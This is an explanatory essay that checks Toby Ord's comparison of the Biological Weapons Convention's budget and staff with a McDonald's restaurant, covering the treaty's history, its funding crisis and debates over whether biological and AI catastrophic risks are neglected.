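# Toby Ord's comparison of the Biological Weapons Convention's budget with a McDonald's restaurant

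## Why the treaty banning biological weapons has so small a staff, 1972 to 2019

*The Precipice* (2020) is a book by the philosopher Toby Ord about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In it, Ord wrote that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Other writers have since repeated the comparison as evidence of neglectedness, which is how few resources go to a problem relative to its size. People use neglectedness to judge how much good additional resources could do. The staff is small because of decisions that governments took, or could not agree to take, between 1972 and 2019.

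### What the Convention bans and what it lacks

Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on 10 April 1972, and it took effect almost three years later, on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapon, and by August 2019 it had 183 member states, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological security. Article I forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that no protective or peaceful purpose can justify. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The same article covers weapons and delivery equipment, and other articles require states to destroy existing stocks, enforce the ban at home and refrain from helping anyone else acquire such weapons. The text does not expressly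 mention the use of biological weapons, but member states agreed in 1996 that the Convention effectively prohibits that too.

Under the Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can do little more than ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The Convention has no verification system, meaning no agreed way to check through declarations or inspections that states comply. A British proposal of 1968 would have required countries to identify facilities and activities with potential weapons uses, but the 1972 text does not require this.

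The treaty also did not create an organisation to oversee it. The International Atomic Energy Agency oversees the nuclear regime, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the chemical weapons treaty with its own inspectors. The Convention's own staff, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, contrast the biological ban with the chemical one in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), noting that no international organisation exists to implement the biological ban. Member states set the Convention's programme, staff and budget at a Review Conference about every five years. The treaty provided for only one such conference, and member states have called each later one themselves. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

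### The verification talks and their collapse

*Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018) is the fullest official history of the attempts to fill these gaps. In 1986 member states took the first step by agreeing to exchange information every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They called these reports confidence-building measures, and in 1991 they added declarations on past weapons programmes, national legislation and vaccine plants. Participation was patchy. By NTI's count, 48 of the Convention's 178 members submitted reports for 2016.

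In 1991 the Third Review Conference also set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and listed 21 potential measures. Some worked at a distance, such as satellite surveillance and monitoring of scientific publications. Others required access to a site, where inspectors might interview staff, take samples or leave instruments running. The experts, who considered only scientific and technical questions, concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the Convention and could be useful "to varying degrees" in building confidence that states were complying.

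A majority of member states then asked for a special conference, which met in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument. The group began work in January 1995 but had spent only eight weeks on substantive negotiation by the end of 1996. From July 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft protocol that negotiators revised from session to session. In April 2001 the chair proposed compromises on every outstanding issue. The group's last scheduled session, that July and August, ended without a protocol or even an agreed report. Horner (2016), in *BWC Parties Prepare for Review Meeting*, attributes the collapse to the Bush administration's rejection of the draft. The Review Conference that opened in November 2001 also failed to adopt a final report and adjourned for a year.

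When delegates returned in November 2002, they settled for yearly meetings from 2003 to 2005 on topics such as national legislation, the security of dangerous pathogens and codes of conduct for scientists. *Biological arms control*, Hart's 2017 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reproduces cost figures that the Convention's staff compiled. The Ad Hoc Group cost about $2.9 million in 2000, its most expensive year in the table. The meetings of 2003 to 2005 cost $542,700 a year, less than a fifth as much. Most of the earlier money had paid for negotiation, and spending fell once those negotiations ended.

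### A unit of three

Until 2006 the Convention had no permanent staff of its own. That year the Sixth Review Conference created the Implementation Support Unit. Arms Control Today's *States Strengthen Biological Weapons Convention* describes the conference as the first successful review since 1996, and *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2007) calls its aims "deliberately modest". The conference decided that the unit would have three full-time staff within the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament department from 2007 to 2011, and that member states would pay for them.

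The same decision lists what the three were to do:

- prepare documents for the Convention's meetings and provide administrative support to them;
- receive the yearly information exchanges, distribute them to member states and report on how many states take part;
- help states carry out the conference's decisions and support the effort to persuade other countries to join.

The conference confined the unit to the tasks on its list. It gave the unit no power to inspect anything or judge whether a state's report was true. The unit could not even post a report on the members-only website without the consent of the state that had submitted it.

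The unit became fully operational on 2 August 2007 and was formally launched later that month. UN Geneva's press release, *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007), explains the unit's size by the treaty's history. During the 1990s member states had tried to build a regime parallel to those for chemical and nuclear weapons. After 2001, when opinions were sharply divided, they turned to better implementing the obligations they already had, and came to see a small unit as useful for that. Three people could never have done the work of the OPCW, but member states did not ask them to, and three was a plausible staff for a treaty whose joint work consisted of meetings and paperwork.

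### Two failures to enlarge it

The unit's workload grew faster than its staff. The 2011 Review Conference renewed the unit's mandate and gave it another task, a database to match requests for assistance with offers. Delegates also had a United Nations estimate for a larger team of five, *Estimated costs of the intersessional programme of the Convention* (2011). The five salaries would have cost $1,097,000 a year. With travel, office costs and the UN's 13 per cent charge for programme support, the unit would have cost $1,333,400. The whole programme, including interpreters and translators for the meetings, would have cost $1,943,400.

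The unit never got the two extra posts. *BTWC 8th RevCon Final Document*, a participant's article on the arms-control blog The Trench, attributes this to a Spanish veto in the last two hours of the 2011 conference. The veto broke with an agreed European Union position, and the writer still found it incomprehensible five years later. The table Hart reproduces nonetheless gives the yearly cost for 2012 to 2015 as $1,943,400, the same sum as in the five-post plan. That figure probably repeats the plan's estimate, so it is a poor guide to what a unit of three cost in those years.

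Supporters of a stronger unit tried again at the Review Conference of November 2016. In December 2015, Horner reported, the United States included the idea in what it called a "realistic agenda" for the conference. An American official warned at the time that under the consensus rule "any naysayer can prevent almost anything". According to Hart's survey of 2016, *Biological arms control*, Iran blocked consensus by insisting that the conference agree to negotiate compliance measures, based partly on the draft that the United States had rejected in 2001. Iran wanted a more ambitious treaty, and other members shared the goal of a binding instrument. But the United States would not reopen those talks, and without agreement on them most of the other proposals failed too.

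The conference left the unit's staff unchanged. Duncan (2017), then a British foreign office minister, told Parliament that it had renewed the three-person unit's mandate for five years and that "a more ambitious work plan proved impossible to secure". (He also said that states had agreed a final declaration, while Hart says they could not, but the two accounts agree on the number of staff.) Member states dropped the yearly meetings of experts and kept one short annual meeting. The Trench's participant recalled that even the unit's survival was briefly in doubt on the last afternoon. The proposal for a larger unit appears to have failed because of the old dispute over verification, since the conference broke down over that issue and not over the cost of two salaries.

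### Who pays, and the cash crisis of 2017

Almost all the money for the unit and the meetings comes from assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that member states must pay. None comes from the UN's regular budget. After member states approve a cost estimate, the UN divides the total according to its scale of assessment, which is based mainly on national income, and sends each government a notice. Most countries' shares are very small. In February 2017, 107 of the 178 member states owed less than $1,000, and 51 of those owed less than $100.

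Governments and the European Union also make voluntary contributions to particular projects outside the assessed budget. Hart puts the European Union's spending between 2006 and 2017 at €6.3 million, mainly to help countries join and apply the treaty. Such contributions can exceed what the assessed budget spends on the same work, but they are earmarked and do not secure the unit's core salaries.

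The weakness of this arrangement became clear a few months after the 2016 conference. On 21 March 2017 the ambassadors of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the three depositary states that keep the treaty's official records, wrote jointly to the other members. They warned that the money in hand would cover the unit's staff contracts only until the end of April, and that the annual meeting planned for December was also at risk. *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017), by the arms-control specialist J. P. Zanders and published by Arms Control Law, gives the figures behind this warning. On 28 February unpaid contributions were $379,557, about a third of the year's budget of $1,109,500, and some of the debts dated from 2001.

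Brazil owed $298,459, or 78.6 per cent of the deficit. By Zanders's account, it had paid only part of its dues, or none, in every year since 2001 except 2011. Overpayments by other states hid part of the shortfall. Contributions for 2017 looked only about $27,000 short, but the money credited included $322,767 in overpayments that the UN in principle had to return, most of it to the United States.

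Late payment had been common for years, but it became dangerous when the UN began to enforce its financial rules more strictly. The rules had always required cash in advance, but new accounting standards and a new administrative system, Umoja, introduced in November 2015, left officials little room to bend them. The UN could no longer renew a contract or convene a meeting until the money for it had arrived. Money also had to stay on its own budget line, so funds for interpreters could not cover a month's salaries, even temporarily. The unit could not replace someone on sick or maternity leave, because the absent person's pay used up the budget line. It had no reserve, and it could not borrow from central UN funds because the Convention is not a UN treaty. The OPCW, by contrast, had a working capital fund to cover such gaps and could suspend the voting rights of states that did not pay.

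The letter had some effect. By 31 March the deficit had fallen to $188,631, and Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (2017) reported in late April that the UN had extended the staff's contracts to the end of the year. Brazil's debt was unchanged, and the December meeting still lacked funds. In September Brookings' *The Biological Weapons Convention at a crossroad* credited the United States and a few other countries with filling the gap, and warned that without a lasting solution the unit might not survive beyond 2018.

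An approved budget funds staff only if governments pay their shares. Governments had approved $1.1 million for 2017, but the three staff still came within about six weeks of losing their jobs over a sum that any of the larger members could easily have covered. A bigger approved budget would not have prevented this by itself, because Brazil's unpaid share would have grown with it. The staff of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which the UN also administers in Geneva, faced the same end-of-April deadline, and Brazil owed 70 per cent of the combined debt across four such agreements. The episode is therefore good evidence that the Biological Weapons Convention's finances were fragile, but weaker evidence that governments cared less about it than about the other treaties.

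At the December meeting, member states restored the meetings of experts for 2018 to 2020. They did not add staff to the unit, which kept three posts until a decision in 2022 to add a fourth. On 8 August 2019, 96 delegations, supported by a secretariat of three officials, met in Geneva to discuss how to strengthen the Convention's institutions. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on institutional strengthening* (2019), several states called for a return to negotiations on a binding instrument with verification measures, and others replied that this was neither realistic nor practicable.

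## What Ord wrote in 2020, and whether the figures are right

### The passage and its source note

Ord makes the comparison in a discussion of engineered pandemics and the institutions meant to prevent them. *Epistemics* (Thorstad 2023), a critical essay on how writers use such examples, quotes the passage at length. Ord first credits the Convention as a symbol of the taboo against biological weapons and as a standing forum for discussing them. He then writes that it has far too little money and no effective means of verification. To illustrate the lack of money, he writes that the Convention has "just four employees, and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's".

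Most of the passage is about the second weakness. Ord writes that the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme for almost twenty years after signing the treaty, that South Africa admitted after apartheid to a programme of its own, and that Iraq was in breach at the time of the first Gulf War. He adds that the United States believed several countries were still developing such weapons, and that Israel had not signed. He does not trace any of these breaches to a shortage of money. Later in the book, he proposes both a much larger budget and a new power to investigate suspected breaches.

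The comparison also appears in the book's discussion of why people neglect existential risks. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020), published shortly before the book, quotes that version, which gives the Convention's annual budget as $1.4 million. Ord claims alongside it that humanity spends more on ice cream every year than on making sure its technologies do not destroy it. He uses the figure here as evidence about humanity's priorities in general, whereas in the passage on pandemics he uses it to describe a problem with one treaty.

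Ord's endnote compares the $1.4 million with an average of $2.8 million a year to run a McDonald's, so he means running costs when he refers to a restaurant's "budget". On his figures, the Convention has half as much. The restaurant figure comes from the McDonald's annual report for 2018. For the Convention's budget, he cites a 2019 document on budgetary and financial matters from the Implementation Support Unit. This appears to be Feakes (2019), *Biological Weapons Convention*, a draft letter explaining to the United Nations how member states wanted it to apply the financial measures they had approved in 2018. Daniel Feakes was the unit's chief at the time.

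### Three posts or four

Member states were paying for three posts in 2020, not four, since the BWC Implementation Support Unit dates the extra post to the 2022 Review Conference. It is unclear whom Ord counted as the fourth. He may have counted someone who worked in the unit's office on a project that a government or the European Union paid for separately, without holding one of the three permanent posts. The unit did have such projects. *News from 2019* (2019), a page kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes a workshop on responding quickly to biological incidents that the unit held that April. Japan paid for it as part of a larger project on preparing for deliberate attacks. But it is only a guess that Ord counted someone on a project like this, and he may simply have had the wrong number.

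The difference does little to weaken his argument, since a staff of three would have supported it more strongly. The unit has also had four approved posts since the 2022 decision, so the figure is now correct even if it was wrong in 2020.

### What the $1.4 million paid for

The $1.4 million was the budget of the whole Convention, which pays for meetings as well as the unit. We can check the sum and roughly divide it between meetings and the unit using figures that Feakes presented to member states in December 2017. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), which publishes daily reports from the Convention's meetings, summarised his figures in *Universalization, the ISU Report and Cost Implications of Programme Options* (2017).

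Of the $1.1 million budget for 2017, $208,000 went to conference services (meeting rooms, interpreters, and the translation and printing of documents). The other $901,000 covered everything else, including the unit. The budget was unusually low that year because member states had agreed on only one annual meeting. Feakes therefore gave provisional costs for fuller programmes, with a yearly total of $1.37 million for five extra days of meetings and $1.6 million for ten.

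According to Hart, member states agreed to hold eight days of expert meetings a year from 2018 to 2020, split into three two-day meetings and two one-day meetings. Linear interpolation between Feakes's two figures gives a cost of about $1.5 million for eight days. Ord's $1.4 million is therefore about right for 2019, if anything slightly low.

If the costs outside conference services stayed near $901,000, the meetings took a little over a third of the $1.4 million and the unit received at most $0.9 million. The meetings take a larger share in Review Conference years. For 2011, the United Nations (2010) estimated conference services at $1,246,100, including its own overhead charge. This included $806,800 for translating documents and producing summary records, and $377,800 for interpretation and meeting services. Hart's table lists a total cost of $2,010,300 for that year, so conference services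 made up about 62 per cent.

The late payments behind the 2017 crisis were continuing when Ord wrote. BWPP's *The closing day of MX4 and the BWC financial situation* (August 2019) reported that unpaid contributions were large enough to endanger the annual meeting that December. At the 2018 meeting, delegates had saved money by holding one day informally and without interpreters, which put some of them at a disadvantage.

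In 2018 member states created the Working Capital Fund, a reserve financed by voluntary donations, to cover short gaps while the UN waited for payments it could reasonably expect. BWPP reported that the fund held roughly $275,000 by late November 2019, or about ten weeks of a $1.4 million budget. BWPP later reported that it had grown to roughly $630,000 by the end of August 2021, and that one donation came from outside government. The fund made the Convention's finances steadier, but it could not replace money that governments never paid.

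### Whose $2.1 million?

The budget has grown since Ord wrote. UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), an introductory brochure, puts the Convention's annual budget at just over $2.1 million. NTI's *The Next 50 Years* (2025) also gives a figure of about $2.1 million, but as the annual budget of the unit and its four staff. If NTI were right, the unit would cost more than $500,000 per employee.

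The brochure is the more reliable source because the unit produced it. Its figure also fits the earlier costs. Scaling the unit's 2017 cost of $901,000 from three staff to four gives about $1.2 million. Feakes's figures imply that each day of meetings costs roughly $50,000, and the Convention now has eighteen such days a year, fifteen for a working group on strengthening the treaty and three for the annual meeting. That adds about $0.9 million, for a total of $2.1 million. This rough reconstruction ignores inflation, but it suggests that the unit accounts for somewhat more than half of the Convention's budget.

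Additional meeting days and a fourth post account for most of the increase since 2019. That year the Convention had twelve days of meetings, counting the four-day annual meeting in December. The six days added since then cost about $0.3 million, and the fourth post costs about the same. Member states agreed on the current schedule of meetings for 2023 to 2026, so the budget has probably stayed near $2.1 million throughout.

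NTI's version is an easy mistake to make, because the unit is the only part of the Convention with an office and staff, and Ord mentions its four employees and the budget in the same sentence. At least a third of the $1.4 million paid for meetings that the four supported, but a reader could reasonably suppose that they had all of it to spend.

### What an average McDonald's takes in and spends

A restaurant has no published budget, so a comparison has to use either its yearly sales or its yearly running costs. McDonald's does not publish the running costs of most of its restaurants, because franchisees run them. Ord's $2.8 million seems to come from the minority the company runs itself. In 2018 McDonald's spent about $8.3 billion on food, wages, rent and other expenses at those restaurants. It had an average of about 2,950 of them that year, which works out to about $2.8 million each.

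These restaurants made up fewer than one in ten of the total and may not be typical. Sales figures are more complete, because McDonald's reports systemwide sales, which Johnson (2025), a business-school case on the company, defines as sales at all restaurants, whether the company or a franchisee runs them. Systemwide sales were just over $100 billion in 2019, from about 38,700 restaurants, or $2.6 million per restaurant. In 2024 they were a little over $130 billion from about 43,500 restaurants, or $3.0 million each. American restaurants sell more, averaging about $2.9 million in 2019 and about $4.0 million in 2024.

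Running costs for all restaurants have to be estimated. In 2018, the restaurants that McDonald's ran itself took in about $10 billion, and their costs were about 83 per cent of that. The table applies the same percentage to the sales of every restaurant. This is approximate, since franchisees also pay rent and fees to McDonald's and wages vary widely between countries. The table's percentages show the Convention's budget, $1.4 million in 2019 and $2.1 million in 2024, as a share of each figure.

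| Average McDonald's restaurant | 2019 | Convention's budget as a share | 2024 | Convention's budget as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, United States | $2.9 million | 48% | $4.0 million | 53% |
| Sales, worldwide | $2.6 million | 54% | $3.0 million | 70% |
| Running costs, United States (estimate) | $2.4 million | 58% | $3.3 million | 64% |
| Running costs, worldwide (estimate) | $2.1 million | 67% | $2.5 million | 84% |

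Ord's claim holds on all four measures in both years. It was comfortably true when he made it, although his figure of "half" depends on which restaurants are counted. The Convention's budget was about two-thirds of the estimated worldwide running costs per restaurant. The gap has since narrowed, because the Convention's budget grew by half between 2019 and 2024 while worldwide sales per restaurant grew by about 15 per cent.

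The result also depends on the year. In 2016, when a Review Conference met, the Convention's budget was $1.97 million, close to the table's estimate of $2.1 million for running a restaurant in 2019. Comparing the Convention's budget with a restaurant's profit would reverse the result, because the restaurants that McDonald's ran itself in 2018 earned about $0.6 million each before the company's central costs. However, people don't normally call a restaurant's profit its budget.

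The unit's share of the 2019 budget was at most $0.9 million, about a third of the average sales of a McDonald's restaurant worldwide. A writer comparing only the Convention's staff with a McDonald's could therefore use a smaller number than Ord did.

### Money outside the budget

All these figures leave out voluntary contributions, which pay for much of the practical help that countries receive in applying the treaty. The European Union has given more than €14 million since 2006. It had given €6.3 million of that by 2017, so its contributions have risen from about €0.5 million a year to close to €1 million.

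Some of it pays for training. The unit lists a fellowship for young scientists from the global South and an EU-funded workshop, held in Qatar in 2024, for officials in the Middle East and North Africa who handle their countries' dealings with the Convention. The EU also helped pay for the brochure that gives the Convention's budget as $2.1 million.

Other donors have paid for specific improvements. Germany helped the unit update the electronic system for the yearly information exchanges, and Ireland helped with the assistance database. Several African member states had asked for help in applying the treaty at home. UNODA says the unit sought money for this from a 2020 initiative on biological threats by the Global Partnership, a group of governments working against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The resulting four-year project has included national workshops in Mauritania, Tunisia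 and Comoros. Canada has granted a further $4.5 million for 2026 to 2029, which would be a little over US$3 million if the sum is in Canadian dollars. Either way, that is roughly US$1 million a year.

There is a fair case for counting this money, since a restaurant's sales include all its income and a like-for-like comparison would include everything that governments spend through the Convention. But donors earmark the money for projects and it stops when those projects end, so the unit cannot move it to the work that most needs doing. Ord was also writing about the Convention's budget, which ordinarily means the amount member states are obliged to pay.

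Whether to count money beyond the assessed budget matters more now than it did in 2020. For 2019, the budget plus €500,000 to €1 million from the EU comes to roughly $2.0 million to $2.5 million. That is below Ord's $2.8 million, but about level with the table's lower estimate of what a restaurant costs to run. For 2024, the assessed budget plus a typical year of EU money comes to a little over $3 million, about what an average McDonald's sells in a year. With the Canadian grant, the total for 2026 would be about $4 million, close to average sales at an American McDonald's. Ord's sentence is still true of the assessed budget, but probably no longer true of all the money governments spend through the Convention.

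## How the comparison became evidence that catastrophic risks, AI included, are neglected

### From a surprising fact to an argument

*The Precipice* came out in Britain on 5 March 2020. Two days later 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, released a long interview with Ord. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) introduced the interview with sixteen facts from the book, a sample of the 87 that Wiblin had copied out because they surprised him or seemed important. The second fact was about the Convention's four employees and its budget, compared with that of a McDonald's restaurant. Wiblin drew no conclusion from the comparison, and he warned that the book was more than "a series of isolated amusing facts". But the list mentioned only the treaty's staff and money, and left out Ord's longer complaint that it has no verification.

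By November 2021 the comparison was part of an argument about where to give money. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, used it in *Improving biosecurity and pandemic preparedness*. The organisation conceded that biosecurity as a whole does not look especially neglected, since the American government was already spending about $3 billion a year on it before Covid-19. But it argued that some areas within the field were "highly neglected", and gave the Convention as its example.

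In *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), John Halstead extended the comparison from one treaty to a whole class of risks. He wrote the book-length report as research for *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Longtermism is the view that influencing the very long-term future is a key moral priority. In the report's summary, Halstead asked readers to imagine a world in which only a few hundred people thought climate change important. Philanthropists there would spend a few million dollars a year on it instead of $10 billion, and society as a whole would spend $1 million instead of $1 trillion. The international institutions responsible would either not exist or have a budget like that of a McDonald's restaurant. Halstead wrote that things were this bad, "and then some", for the other global catastrophic risks, by which he meant engineered viruses, advanced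 AI and nuclear war.

Halstead asked what a person should do with their time and money given how everyone else already spends theirs. He thought the other risks were "more pressing on the margin because they are so neglected", so his argument depends heavily on how much everyone else spends. He was not arguing that the world should spend less on climate change.

A reader of the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, replied that the passage overstated the problem. The commenter agreed that the world was absurdly underinvesting. But governments had spent billions on biodefence, though not in ways well designed for the worst cases, and gave a great deal of attention and money to nuclear proliferation. Surveys also found that many experts and members of the public considered these risks important. Two foundations with priorities close to Halstead's,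 Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, were by then spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on catastrophic risks. The commenter thought the Convention's low budget was in significant part a problem of political coordination and not simply a shortage of money. Halstead accepted these points and said he would amend the passage, but the forum version kept the original wording.

(One of the commenter's examples did not last. The Future Fund drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November.)

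These uses of the comparison all came from people close to Ord. He co-founded Giving What We Can, advised 80,000 Hours, and had recruited MacAskill to the movement both organisations belong to. Giving What We Can cites *The Precipice* for the figures. Readers who saw the comparison in several places were therefore seeing one claim repeated, so its spread is not independent evidence that it is right.

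### What the inference assumes

Put together, the later uses of the comparison make an argument with four parts:

1. The Convention's budget is tiny.
2. That budget is a fair sign of how much the world does about biological catastrophe.
3. The other catastrophic risks are in the same position.
4. Extra money spent on these risks would therefore do an unusual amount of good.

The Convention's budget is smaller than what an average McDonald's takes in or spends, but treating that budget as a sign of the world's whole effort is misleading.

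### What the world spends on biological risk

80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* now uses total spending to argue that the problem is neglected. It puts American biodefence spending at about $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026, and cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks. In 2019 the United States alone spent about 12,000 times the Convention's budget, so an estimate of world spending based on that budget would have been at least 10,000 times too low.

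The worldwide figure is rough. It appears to come from *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a study for Open Philanthropy that took its author no more than 40 hours. The author used a deliberately loose definition of biosecurity and thought the totals were probably right to within a factor of two or three, or about five after allowing for disagreement about what counts as biosecurity. An early version put the American share of government spending at about 90 per cent because the author had mistaken a five-year budget request for a single year's. A reader pointed out the error, and the corrected share was about a quarter.

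The American figures depend just as much on definitions. Giving What We Can put federal spending before the pandemic at about $3 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $17 billion that 80,000 Hours gives for 2019. Even the lower figure is more than 2,000 times the Convention's budget at the time.

Defenders of the neglect claim reply that very little of this money is meant for the worst cases. Most of it goes to ordinary public health, known diseases and vaccines, and would do less against a pathogen engineered to spread widely and kill most of the people it infected. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* attributes only about $1 billion of the $130 billion to philanthropy, and about 4 per cent of that, roughly $40 million a year, goes to the areas most relevant to global catastrophe. Its author found almost no philanthropic money for advanced protective equipment or germ-killing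 ultraviolet light outside effective altruism, the movement around the forum and the two charities.

However, counting only money labelled for this purpose can understate the effort. A vaccine factory built for influenza might also help against an engineered virus. Gregory Lewis, who contributed to the 80,000 Hours article, tried to allow for this by weighting spending by how much it helps against the worst cases. He estimated about $1 billion a year, most of it from work that does not explicitly target those cases. The table compares these totals with the Convention's budget, using $1.4 million for 2019 and $2.1 million for everything else.

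| Spending on biological risk | Amount a year | Multiple of the Convention's budget |
|---|---|---|
| United States biodefence, 2019 | $17 billion | about 12,000 |
| United States biodefence, 2026 | $27 billion | about 13,000 |
| Worldwide, all disease outbreaks | $130 billion | about 62,000 |
| Worldwide, weighted for the worst cases (Lewis) | $1 billion | about 480 |
| Philanthropy for the worst cases only | $40 million | about 19 |

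Lewis's figure is under 1 per cent of the worldwide total, so the defenders have a good case. If a worst-case pandemic could kill billions of people, $1 billion a year is little to spend on preventing one. But that case depends on Lewis's estimate and others like it, and the Convention's budget adds almost nothing to it, since even the narrowest total in the table is nineteen times larger.

Government spending after Covid-19 is better evidence of neglect. Many specialists had expected a burst of spending followed by a return to neglect. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord said that even the burst had not come, and called spending on defence against future pandemics "disappointingly weak" in Britain and worse in the United States. Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, made a similar point in comments on the forum, writing that the Biden administration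 had asked Congress for a pandemic prevention programme much like the one people in the field wanted, and that Congress had turned it down as a low priority. American biodefence spending has still risen by about 59 per cent since 2019, before adjusting for inflation. That would be a substantial increase for most government programmes, but it is modest after a pandemic that killed at least seven million people.

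The Convention's budget may be a better guide to how much governments spend together on keeping one another from making biological weapons, a narrower aim that vaccines and hospital capacity do not serve. Even then, it leaves out what governments pay to send diplomats to Geneva, voluntary contributions, and whatever intelligence agencies spend on watching for secret programmes.

### Are the other risks in the same position?

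Halstead's claim about institutions is wrong for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends hundreds of millions of euros a year and has inspectors. His other figures are also too low. He wrote that society as a whole spends the equivalent of $1 million on each of these risks, but American biodefence alone cost thousands of times as much. His figures are also inconsistent, because he has philanthropists, who are part of society, spending a few million. He may have meant the figures as a vivid illustration, but they appear in a paragraph where he asks readers to compare sizes.

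There is better support for a narrower claim, that private organisations working on these risks are short of money. Ord reported that the MacArthur Foundation had supplied about 45 per cent of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and that experts had to leave the field when it withdrew. He thought their help was needed more than at any time in three decades. Giving What We Can cites an older example, the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. The conferences helped make several nuclear treaties possible, yet they seem to have been close to insolvency for much of that period. In both cases, a group with a plausible record of reducing risk struggled to raise sums that are tiny by government standards. These cases are closer to the Convention's own near-failure in 2017 than to a world that spends nothing on such risks.

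### When a small budget means that money goes far

The argument that neglect makes donations unusually valuable relies on diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem can take the best opportunities, leaving less valuable ones for those who come later. People often simplify this by assuming that each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. If so, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/R, where R is the amount already going to the problem.

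The estimated value of an extra dollar then depends on the choice of R. An extra dollar looks about 62,000 times as valuable if R is the Convention's $2.1 million as it does if R is the worldwide $130 billion. If the correct figure is Lewis's $1 billion, using the Convention's budget exaggerates the value by a factor of about 480. Using that budget would be accurate only if the Convention were the world's entire effort.

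If R is the Convention's own budget, because the donor would be giving to the Convention, then the size of the problem has to shrink too. Shulman's example is cash transfers in a country of a billion people. A programme for one town of a thousand people could be called a million times more neglected than a national programme, but it would also do a millionth of the good, so the two cancel out. Almost any problem looks neglected if one divides it into small enough pieces. The Convention's small budget would be a sign of unusual opportunity only if the Convention could remove a large share of biological risk, and a restaurant's turnover is not evidence that it could.

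Observers disagree about how much the Convention can do. OscarD, who watched the Geneva meetings that December, judged it "dysfunctional and slow and not very useful in preventing biorisk" in *Reflections on the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023). Others on the forum replied that it costs little, that it gives experts a place to warn governments about new dangers, and that governments time their announcements for its meetings. On either view, the value of more money depends on what the Convention would do with it.

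### Extending the claim to AI

AI looked like the clearest case of neglect when Ord was writing. Giving What We Can contrasts the $3 billion a year that the American government spent on biosecurity with about $10 million spent on AI safety in 2017. At Ord's figure of $2.8 million each, $10 million would have covered the running costs of three or four McDonald's restaurants. A comparison with McDonald's would therefore have given a fair idea of total spending on AI safety, though not on biosecurity.

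Ord later described how, in about sixteen months, the risk of extinction from AI went from a speculative academic concern to a major topic for governments. In late 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the subject at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

The budgets of government AI bodies vary widely. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is about what two and a half American McDonald's restaurants sell in a year. The EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on general-purpose AI models, had more than a hundred staff by 2025. All three have duties besides preventing catastrophes, so their budgets overstate what governments spend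 on that work. Still, each is much larger than the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, which has four people and receives a share of the convention's $2.1 million budget.

Total spending on AI safety research is harder to estimate. Much of the research takes place inside companies that rarely publish what they spend on it, and deciding what counts as safety work is as difficult as it is in biosecurity. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some respects but also a better product. Shulman argues for distinguishing the work of people trying to prevent a catastrophe from the work of AI company staff in general. He adds that in some technical areas, such as deliberately trying to make models misbehave, people worried about catastrophe are a noticeable share of those involved.

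All of these public budgets are very small compared with what companies spend on building AI. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI in that financial year, and its spending has risen since. The $80 billion is roughly 600 times the British and American sums combined, although the British money was for more than one year.

People can easily confuse two claims about spending on AI safety. The first is that the absolute amount is tiny, as the McDonald's comparison suggests, which was true in 2017 but no longer is. The second is that the amount is tiny relative to investment in AI, which is true and has probably become more so as that investment has grown. 80,000 Hours judges that AI safety and governance became somewhat less neglected from 2023 but are still neglected relative to biosecurity.

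The ratio to investment would fall by half if companies doubled their spending on data centres, even if safety research stayed the same. That fall would be a good reason for concern if the larger data centres produced more dangerous systems, but much less of one if they mostly served more customers with the same models. Judging whether the world spends too little requires an estimate of what additional safety work would cost and how much risk it would remove.

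### Costs and benefits instead of a comparison

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, try to make such an estimate for nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They use the method American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, and give no weight to whether future generations come to exist.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next century from Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. If the risk is the same every decade, that is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, the average American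 has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

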